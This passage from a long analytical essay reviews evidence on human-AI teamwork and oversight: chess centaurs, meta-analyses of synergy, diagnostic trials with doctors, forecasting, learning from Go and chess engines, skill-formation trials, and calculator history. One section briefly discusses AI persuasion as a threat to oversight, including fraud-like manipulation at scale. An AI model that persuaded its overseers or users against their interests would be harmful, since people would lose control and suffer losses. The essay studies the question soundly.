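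We would expect this from the arithmetic. As Leela improved, there were fewer occasions to overrule it, and a manager had to be increasingly good at recognising them. Maia still suggested good moves, but by then no practical manager could recognise them.

No human took part, so the result is about a model of a human. Maia imitates the moves of a strong club player but contributes nothing else, whereas freestyle players compared engines, directed their searches and prepared openings against particular opponents. A person might find the decisive moments by methods these managers lacked. The oracle, however, probably makes the potential look larger than it is, because it knew how the opponent would reply. Some of its advantage came from that foresight, which no knowledge of the partners' strengths could provide.

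### Whether the contribution can move elsewhere

A more hopeful reading of chess history is that people stop being useful in one role and become useful in another. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of recent chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) propose that what humans contribute can change. In chess, they argue, it moved from judging positions to selecting, configuring and tuning engines. They use the term "dynamic complementarity boundary" for the shifting line between tasks on which a person and a machine together beat the stronger of the two and tasks on which they do not.

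They agree that a person does damage by continuing to intervene in a decision that a machine makes far better. The person has few chances to improve the machine's choice and many to make it worse, and so becomes what they call an "asymmetric error channel". This is the synergy condition in words. But they think the same person may remain valuable at a higher level, by setting objectives, choosing tools, handling exceptions or governing the whole system.

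The evidence for the higher level is weaker. Ciancarini and Pareschi rely mainly on Krakowski and colleagues, whose tournament data compare people only with each other. To show that human configuration adds something, researchers would have to compare an engine configured by a person with one configured by a program. Such comparisons are rare even for ordinary teamwork. Only seven of the 84 groups of studies in the review evaluated synergy between humans and AI.

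There is also no general reason for machines to be worse at higher-level work. Deciding which partner to trust is a higher-level task than choosing a move, and in Shoresh and Loewenstein's team of nearly equal partners, a trained network did it better than a chess expert. Selecting tools and handling exceptions can also be done well or badly, so machines may overtake people at these tasks too.

Setting objectives is at least partly different. Someone who would rather lose an interesting game than draw a dull one isn't making a mistake that a stronger engine could correct. The human contribution is most secure where the right answer depends on what the people involved want. But this doesn't show that people will understand the work machines do towards those objectives, or catch errors in it.

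### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

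On the outcomes the researchers measured, people with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average effect of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The typical experiment thus found augmentation (the AI helped the person) without synergy (the pair did not beat the better of the two).

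The average hides a sharp division, which depends on who was better to begin with.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the division especially well, because the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy were the same in each. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People alone scored 55 per cent on the reviews and 81 per cent on the birds. With the AI's help, they scored 69 per cent on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90 per cent on the birds, better than people or the AI alone.

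To raise the score on the birds from 73 to 90 per cent, the participants must have correctly identified at least 63 per cent of the pictures that the AI got wrong. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5 per cent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people lose the ability to supervise a machine's individual answers at about the time it overtakes them, which weakens the claim that they keep pace.

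Open-ended work looked more promising, perhaps because some parts of it suit people and others suit machines. A person can come up with the idea for a picture and leave the details to an image generator. But only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from open-ended tasks, and most of the experiments took place before chatbots became common.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the evidence with experiments on generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again did better than people alone, with an average effect of 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, with an average effect of −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). When the researchers removed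 eight unusual experiments, the second effect shrank to −0.20.

The larger loss is not good evidence that things have got worse since 2024, because the intervals overlap and the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies. It does show that the switch to generative AI has not produced synergy on average. However, the estimate rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, or about 9 per cent. The rest came without a score for the AI alone, so it is impossible to tell whether the person added anything. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear well after the models they test, so the results mostly describe AI systems weaker than those of late 2026.

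Synergy was more common when people and AI did different parts of a task than when both did all of it. This is only a correlation, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. But it is plausible, because a person working on a separate part can't make the machine's part worse. Dividing a task this way still requires someone to find parts that people do better.

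Although pairs do worse on average than their better member, some beat both. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on managing stock in which people and a language model both received recommendations from a conventional optimisation program. People who also saw the language model's advice scored 0.534 on average. The better of the person and the language model, each working without the other, scored 0.484, so teamwork raised the result by about 10 per cent. We would learn more about whether people keep pace if someone repeated the experiment with each new generation of models, as the chess tournaments unintentionally did with engines.

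### Doctors with AI

Medicine offers the best evidence on trained professionals, because several trials have tested doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI on the same cases. In 2024, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent for doctors with the model and 74 per cent for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

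One explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use a chatbot well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 for collaboration. It assessed each case independently, compared its assessment with the doctor's, pointed out where they agreed and disagreed, and invited discussion. In a trial with 70 clinicians, those who consulted the model from the start scored 85 per cent. Those who first worked alone scored 75 per cent before seeing its assessment and 82 per cent afterwards.

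The better design clearly helped, but it did not produce synergy. The model alone scored 90 per cent according to the paper's summary and 87 per cent according to its results section, and both figures are higher than either group's score. The difference was not statistically significant, and the model's score rests on only 30 answers, so the trial can't rule out that the teams were as good as the model or slightly better. Unexpectedly, when doctors entered their own opinion first, the model's supposedly independent analysis seemed to shift towards it, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

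A trial on diagnosing kidney disease shows most clearly how doctors lose the benefit. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses per case, and an answer counted as right if it included the correct one. Doctors without AI were right in 37.2 per cent of cases. The other group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Their final answers were right in 57.5 per cent of cases, while GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1 per cent.

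Bad advice rarely misled the doctors. Of the 69 answers that were initially right, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. But the doctors were bad at accepting good advice. When the doctor was wrong and the suggestion was right, the doctor's final answer was still wrong in 93 of 178 cases.

By a rough calculation, doctors could not have made up for this even by correcting every error GPT-5 made. The reported percentages imply about 272 answers in the group with AI. If GPT-5 was as accurate on those cases as it was overall, it was wrong in about 62 of them. Correcting them all would have gained the doctors 62 right answers, fewer than the 93 they lost. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a study of how doctors revise their diagnoses, similarly found that individual physicians with AI assistance corrected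 only between 35 and 47 per cent of the diagnoses they had first got wrong.

Doctors' ability to correct the machine is also limited because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients while an AI assistant listened. In about half of the consultations, the doctors could not see its suggestions. When those hidden suggestions were wrong, the doctors reached a matching diagnosis on their own in about 39 per cent of cases.

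*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes a study of 81 orthopaedic physicians who assessed the same patients twice, a month apart, first alone and then with an AI system called OrthoPilot. Average scores for the three levels of experience ranged from 56.2 to 65.4 per cent without OrthoPilot and from 72.7 to 76.0 per cent with it. The system alone scored 80.0 per cent. Assistance nearly eliminated the advantage of experience, much as engines eliminated the advantage of a high chess rating. The least experienced doctors using OrthoPilot scored higher than the experts working without it, but doctors at every level scored lower with the system than it did alone.

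| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, general diagnosis | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, general diagnosis | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, orthopaedics | 56–65% | 73–76% | 80% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The studies score answers differently, so scores can be compared only within a row. In all four, doctors with AI scored between doctors alone and AI alone.

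The same order appears when doctors judge images. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings from two earlier studies in which clinicians read chest X-rays or looked for melanoma, a skin cancer, with and without AI. In all six settings studied, clinicians with AI were more accurate than clinicians alone and less accurate than the AI alone, although in two of the X-ray settings the improvement over clinicians alone could be due to chance. Khosravi and Huo contrast this with a programming benchmark designed for collaboration, on which an AI agent solved 0.67 per cent of the problems, people solved 18.89 per cent and the two together solved 31.11 per cent. People contributed a great deal there, but they were also far better than the agent.

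Some of the newest studies don't show whether people improve on the AI's advice, because they report no comparable score for the AI alone. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed medical guidelines 50.5 per cent of the time alone and 70.0 per cent after reading an AI system's recommendations. On cases outside their own field, they went from 30.2 to 60.4 per cent. These gains would benefit patients greatly if they hold up in practice. But the doctors could have added a lot to the AI's advice, added nothing, or made it worse.

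All this evidence favours the AI in one respect. A written case is a tidy summary: somebody has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and left out most of what was irrelevant. In real care, doctors do this work, and the AI's diagnosis depends on it. The assistant in the Spanish consultations had only a conversation steered by the doctor to work from, so its performance depended on the doctor's. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a review of clinical studies in which language models outperformed humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians experienced. The trials therefore give little support to replacing doctors, but they do show that when a doctor and a stronger AI have the same information, giving the doctor the final decision usually reduces accuracy.

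### Forecasting and persuasion

Machines have a clear lead in chess, scans and kidney cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think no such lead is possible on many important tasks. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that such tasks have a high "irreducible error". The outcomes depend so much on chance that nobody can predict them well, and skilled people are already close to the limit.

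Forecasters commonly measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent, will average 0.21 on elections like this one, because even someone who knows the exact chances can't know who will win. A forecaster who says 60 per cent will average 0.22, of which 0.21 is irreducible and only 0.01 comes from the difference in skill.

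Such a difference is hard to detect. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions of this kind. A tie between people and AI over a few dozen elections would therefore be weak evidence that they are equally good, as with drawn chess games. It would be better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that any difference has little effect on results. But what counts as "meaningful" depends on the stakes. An investor who makes thousands of bets, or a government deciding whether to prepare for a war, may care a lot about the difference between 60 and 70 per cent.

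In their prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor mean trained forecasters, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. An AI system that beats the general public or a single expert would not refute them. They admit that the wording is somewhat imprecise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means that events don't happen at the rates the forecaster's probabilities imply.

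None of the experiments with doctors or chess players tests this prediction. A fair test would have people and AI answer the same questions about future events, at the same time and with access to the same news. The events would have to be in the future because a model's training data may include the outcomes of past events. The test would also need enough questions to detect a small lead.

People can improve an AI's forecasts even if the AI is the better forecaster. This is easier than correcting a diagnosis, because anyone can average two probabilities without knowing when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI's forecasts typically miss the true chance by 5 percentage points and a person's by 10, and that the two sets of errors are unrelated. A simple average misses by 5.6 points, which is worse than the AI alone, but an average that gives the person one fifth of the weight misses by only 4.5.

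The benefit depends on people and AI making different errors. In this example it disappears if the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5, and the correlation could easily be higher for people who read the same news as the AI or consult it before making up their minds. The team also has to choose how much weight to give its human members, and if it gives them an equal say, it will do worse than the machine alone.

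Persuasion matters more directly for oversight, since an AI that could talk its overseers into anything would be hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, and they say that existing tests mostly measure something easier. In one set of tests, researchers asked people after a conversation with an AI whether they believed a claim, which requires no sacrifice. In another, the AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. So even if AI won every contest to change people's opinions, that would not disprove the prediction.

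That makes the prediction hard to test, because researchers can't ethically cause participants serious losses. Fraud would be more informative than most experiments, since fraudsters do persuade people to hand over their savings and their success is measurable. Narayanan and Kapoor mention limited patience as a minor human weakness whose place in the prediction is uncertain, but it may matter more in fraud. A system no more convincing than a skilled con artist in any single conversation could still do far more damage if it can hold a million conversations at once and continue each for months.

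## Whether people learn from machines that outperform them

A person who adds nothing to a machine's answers may still learn from them. Players who lose every game to a chess engine can study why they lost, and then do better in tournaments that ban engines. If people learned fast enough this way, they would match machines without help, which is the most demanding sense of keeping pace. Chess and Go provide the best long-run evidence, because databases preserve decades of games that people played unaided.

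### Chess computers as training partners

The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players had almost no access to such machines until 1989, because the West embargoed electronics and Soviet factories made no competing product. *Training with AI*, by Gaessler and Piezunka, uses this delay as a natural experiment, comparing how tournament players' results changed in the two regions from 1970 to 2000. The two groups showed no systematic difference before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and they lost their lead after 1989, as would be expected if chess computers made people better.

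Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points. A player who gained 11 points on an equal opponent would be expected to score about 51.6 points in a hundred games instead of 50. The 11-point estimate covers everyone who lived where the computers were on sale, including people who never used one, so the gain for users was probably larger.

Other differences between Western Europe and the Soviet Union might have produced the same pattern, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for more specific evidence that chess computers were responsible. Early computers always opened the same way with White, which made them dull opponents, so their owners usually took White themselves. Western players' moves improved more in games with White than with Black, though the difference could be due to chance. Stronger evidence is that only players weaker than the best computer on the market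 that year gained. The first computers played at amateur level at best, but by 2000 the best played at grandmaster level or above and could train almost anyone.

The computers seem to have helped mainly by replacing scarce human opponents. Players gained less from them in countries that already held many chess events, and players with access to computers entered fewer tournaments.

But the machines were an incomplete substitute. When an opponent blundered, players with access to chess computers were less likely to turn the mistake into a win than players without access. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that computers don't tire or lose concentration, so people who train against them get little practice at exploiting the mistakes of opponents who do.

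### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Other superhuman programs followed over the next year or so, and professionals began to study with them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study used a later program, KataGo, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

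The quality of professional Go play barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply. This fits the chess result, since Go programs before 2016 were weaker than professionals, who could learn little from them.

Professionals also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. For decades that move had come later and later as the stock of known sequences grew, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. The new moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, they scored 0.61 points lower than familiar moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards they scored only 0.09 points lower, even though the familiar moves had improved by 0.60.

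A sceptic could say that the professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. Memorising probably accounts for some of the improvement, but three results suggest that it cannot account for all of it:

- Quality also rose among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice.
- It rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21.
- It rose for replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

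The study has no comparison group like the Soviet chess players, who went without the machines for another twelve years, so it can't rule out that something else changed in professional Go at about the same time. It also covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI. Still, such a large change after six flat decades seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

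Go professionals had to work out for themselves why the programs' moves were good. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract the ideas behind a program's moves and teach them directly. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that led AlphaZero to choose its plans, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and only if another program played better after training on examples of it.

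Four grandmasters, rated between 2600 and 2800, then each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each set contained only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement amounts to one puzzle. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. That change is probably too large to be luck, but the study had no control group, and the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect strange moves.

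The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the ideas. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, drawing a pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and went from finding none of four AlphaZero moves based on this concept to finding two of four. At other times, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more conventional one.

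Experts can therefore learn from a machine that is far ahead of them. But a research team had to prepare the lessons, and the grandmasters still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Nobody tested whether they remembered the ideas later or won more games by using them.

### Did people catch up?

All three studies found that people improved, but the machines were improving too. In chess, the highest official human rating rose by about 100 points in 42 years, from Bobby Fischer's 2785 in 1972 to Garry Kasparov's 2851 in 1999 and Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. Over most of the same period, chess computers went from playing like amateurs to playing far better than any human. Rybka 3, the 2008 engine that Naroditsky used in his match, was rated about 3050, and the Stockfish of 2014 was rated 3290, so engines gained about 240 points in six years, more than twice the rise in the human record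 since 1972.

The gap between Carlsen's peak and Stockfish's rating that year implies that he would score very roughly nine points in a hundred games.

Human ratings are also a poor measure of how much people have learned, because Elo ratings are relative. If every player improved by the same amount, nobody's rating would change, which is why Gaessler and Piezunka needed players without computers for comparison. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of competitive programmers that also reviews the chess research, reports that training with computers mainly helped lower-rated players and left ratings at world-champion level flat. The best players may still have improved by more than their ratings suggest.

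The Go study avoids this problem by measuring the quality of moves directly. It used KataGo to judge the moves of every year, so it shows that professionals moved closer to that program, but not whether they moved closer to the best program available at the time. In October 2017, 19 months after AlphaGo defeated Lee, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo Zero had beaten that version 100 games to nil, a larger improvement than any human has made in the same amount of time.

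The capability gap therefore widened in both games even as people learned. One reason to expect the same elsewhere is that a new version of a program can start with all the strength of the old one, while every new chess player starts as a beginner and has a few decades to improve.

People can benefit from what a machine teaches them without matching its performance, and someone checking its work may need only enough skill to recognise certain mistakes. It therefore still matters whether the AI systems now used at work and school make people better or worse at doing tasks without them.

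### Customer support agents

Unlike a chess computer, which plays against its owner, an AI assistant does part of its user's work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied the gradual introduction of such an assistant to a software company's customer support staff, using data on 5,172 agents. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

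Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved most, and agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

These results describe performance with the assistant. To find out what the agents had learned, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages of the assistant, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished their chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than they had before its introduction. The gain was small for agents who had used the assistant for one month and larger for those who had used it for three.

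Only agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start kept this advantage. Those who had often ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages than before they had the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. For instance, an agent who never tries a more enthusiastic tone won't learn that customers respond well to it.

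Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the problems that came up during them may have been unusual. The researchers could measure only how long these chats took, not whether the agents solved the customers' problems, and speed can be a misleading measure of that. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba in which AI assistance shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days.

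### A school trial

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a Turkish high school in 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on their own and then took an exam without notes or computers. The exam problems closely resembled the practice problems.

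The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some students had only their books and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but also had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The table shows approximate scores, calculated from the average for students without AI and the estimated effect of each chatbot.

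| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 64% | 32% |

Compared with books and notes alone, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered scores by 17 per cent on an exam that students took without AI. GPT Tutor, which was better designed, raised practice scores by 127 per cent but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

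Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mostly used GPT Base as a "crutch". The students' most common message was a request for the answer. GPT Base gave the correct answer to the practice problems only about half the time, so the students who used it might have done badly because they learned its mistakes. But the researchers found no clear difference in the harm to exam performance between problems on which it often made errors of reasoning and problems on which it rarely did.

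Students with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. So people who feel that a tool is making them more capable may be judging how well they perform with its help.

### Software engineers learning a new tool

Professionals can fail to learn in the same way. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial at the AI company Anthropic. Fifty-two software engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

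Engineers with the assistant learned less than those without it, averaging 50 per cent on the quiz compared with 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

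The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the engineers without AI got better at this because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. If so, the engineers who used the assistant got less practice in one of the skills they would need to check its work.

The AI group was split in a way that average scores don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the engineers at work and sorted the engineers by how they used the assistant.

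| Use of the assistant | Engineers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

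The twelve engineers in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent. The twelve in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, as good as the engineers without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who wanted to understand the code might have scored well with any tool or none. We therefore can't conclude from these scores that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

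The trial tested knowledge a few minutes after the task, so it shows little about what the engineers would have known after a month of using Trio. More than half of them had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. Never-skilling, or failing to learn in the first place, is therefore also a risk for experienced engineers when they use a library that is new to them.

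### Effort and feedback

One explanation that fits most of these results is that people learn a skill when they attempt the task themselves and then find out how well they did. People playing against a chess computer have to choose their own moves, and they lose ground when they choose badly. GPT Base made it easy to skip the attempt, while GPT Tutor made it harder. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the research, connects this to an older finding in psychology that practice that feels harder often produces more durable learning.

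Several newer trials that Fan summarises had similar results. Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that AI help improved people's immediate performance but harmed their later unaided performance, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Contractor and Reyes found that an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test, and that most of the gain lasted at least a week. The people who gained most had used it to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Kumar and colleagues had people practise responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts, and the participants improved a great deal.

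The effects are easier to compare in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. For the school trial, the table divides the change in exam scores by the standard deviation among students without AI.

| Trial | Participants | Effect on skill, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, software engineers | 52 | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 in all three groups | −0.19 |
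| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Nearly 1,000 in all three groups | −0.01 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | +0.27 |
| Kumar and colleagues, empathy | 968 | +0.98 |

The trials tested different skills after different intervals, so small differences between rows mean little. But the results vary widely enough to rule out any general claim that using AI makes people more or less capable.

Effort explains the support agents' results less well. The agents who wrote their own replies should have learned most, but only those who followed the assistant's suggestions closely were faster during outages. Perhaps copying works when much of the skill lies in things people can imitate, such as a useful question or a reassuring phrase, and when the customer's reaction shows at once whether they worked. A student who copies the answer to a maths problem has no method to imitate. Agents willing to follow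 advice might also have improved faster without the assistant.

More effort doesn't always help, either. Alsaiari and colleagues compared kinds of AI feedback in a semester-long trial with 329 students, which Fan also summarises. The odds that a student revised their work were about three times as high with specific directions as with only prompts to reflect on it. Novices often didn't know what to do with the prompts.

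No study has tested the explanation directly. As Fan points out, some experiments randomly assigned people to different versions of an AI tool and others randomly gave people access to AI, but none randomly assigned who did the thinking. The tool alone doesn't determine that, since a student can read hints passively or work hard to check a chatbot's answer. The school trial is also harder to interpret because GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, both gave hints and had the correct solutions. A better test would give everyone the same AI with the same information, require some people to attempt each problem before seeing the AI's answer, and test everyone weeks later without AI. Researchers would need to repeat this for several kinds of work to learn whether one explanation covers them all.

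### Reasons to learn

Chess and Go players also have a strong motive to learn, because serious tournaments ban engines. Most office workers have less of one, because they can expect to keep their tools. Yao's study of programmers offers some evidence that this motive matters. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some of them also competed in elite competitions that prohibit AI and supervise entrants in person.

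Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for habits that AI use might produce, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users who did not appear in the supervised competitions, those who showed these habits more strongly improved by about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of 6 per cent of the average gain. Among those who did appear, there was no clear relationship between the habits and improvement. Yao interprets this to mean that qualifying rounds without AI admit people who used it to learn and exclude people who used it to avoid practice. If so, the competitions select people who already learn well, and may not help anyone learn better. The habits are also an uncertain sign of AI use, because a programmer who is improving without AI will solve more problems at the first attempt too.

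How much people learn from AI may also depend on their experience. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which AI improved the documents that patent lawyers drafted with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them scored well and more scored poorly. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

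Never-skilling is a claim about whole careers, but most of these trials lasted between an hour and a few months. The closest thing to long-term evidence concerns an older technology, surgical robots. Yao cites a 2019 study by Beane of surgical training after hospitals introduced them. The robots did not outperform surgeons or operate without them, but they let an expert at the console control the whole procedure with less help from trainees. The usual way of learning surgery, by taking part in it, therefore stopped working, though some trainees found other ways to practise.

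## What calculators did to arithmetic skill

Most trials of AI tools have lasted a few months at most, but children have used calculators for about half a century. *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (Worth, 1986) cites research finding that by 1981 more than 75 per cent of American nine-year-olds owned a calculator or could use one at home. People have not kept pace with calculators, yet hardly anyone thinks people have lost control of arithmetic.

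### When computers were people

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who did long calculations for a living. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised workers into three tiers to produce huge tables of logarithms. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into lists of simple steps, and several dozen computers carried out the steps, which required only addition and subtraction.

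During the Second World War, the US Army employed women at the University of Pennsylvania to calculate the paths of artillery shells. A person with a desk calculator needed 20 hours or more to calculate one path. ENIAC, an electronic computer that the university built for the Army, took about 30 seconds. The Army chose six of the women to program ENIAC, which moved them up to de Prony's second tier, where people decided which steps to carry out. Over the next few decades, the occupation of human computer disappeared. Programming eventually employed far more people than computing by hand ever had, but being quick at sums was little help with it.

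Engineers who did their own calculations used a slide rule, whose scales represent numbers by distances proportional to their logarithms. Because log(ab) = log a + log b, a user can multiply two numbers by sliding one scale along another to add their distances. The answer has about three digits and no decimal point. The setting for 1.2 × 2.5 is the same as for 12 × 250, so the user has to make a rough estimate to know whether the answer is 3 or 3,000. Electronic calculators, which place the decimal point automatically, replaced the slide rule in the 1970s. *Estimation techniques for arithmetic*, a paper on teaching people to estimate, reported soon afterwards that the last major slide rule company had closed.

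### The abacus contest of 1946

In November 1946, the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored a contest in Tokyo between an abacus and an electric calculating machine. Kojima reports the results in *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory*. The abacus operator, Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, was a champion from the savings bureau of Japan's postal ministry. His opponent, Private Thomas Wood, had won a competition to find Japan's most expert electric calculator operator. Both men were 22, according to the Slide Rule Museum's *The $1 Lightning Calculator*.

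Matsuzaki won by four points to one. He added 50 numbers of three to six digits in about 75 seconds, while Wood took about two minutes. In subtraction he finished 22 to 34 seconds ahead. Division was much closer. Matsuzaki won one heat by about 11 seconds and another by 4, and lost the third by 4. Wood won multiplication.

The pattern suggests that the abacus could win at addition because moving the beads to enter a number also adds it, whereas Wood had to key each number in before his machine could add it. Fifty numbers of this length have roughly 225 digits in total, so Matsuzaki handled about three digits a second and Wood about two. A better mechanism would not have helped Wood key the numbers in faster. Multiplication requires more work from the machine for each digit entered, so the motor helped more there.

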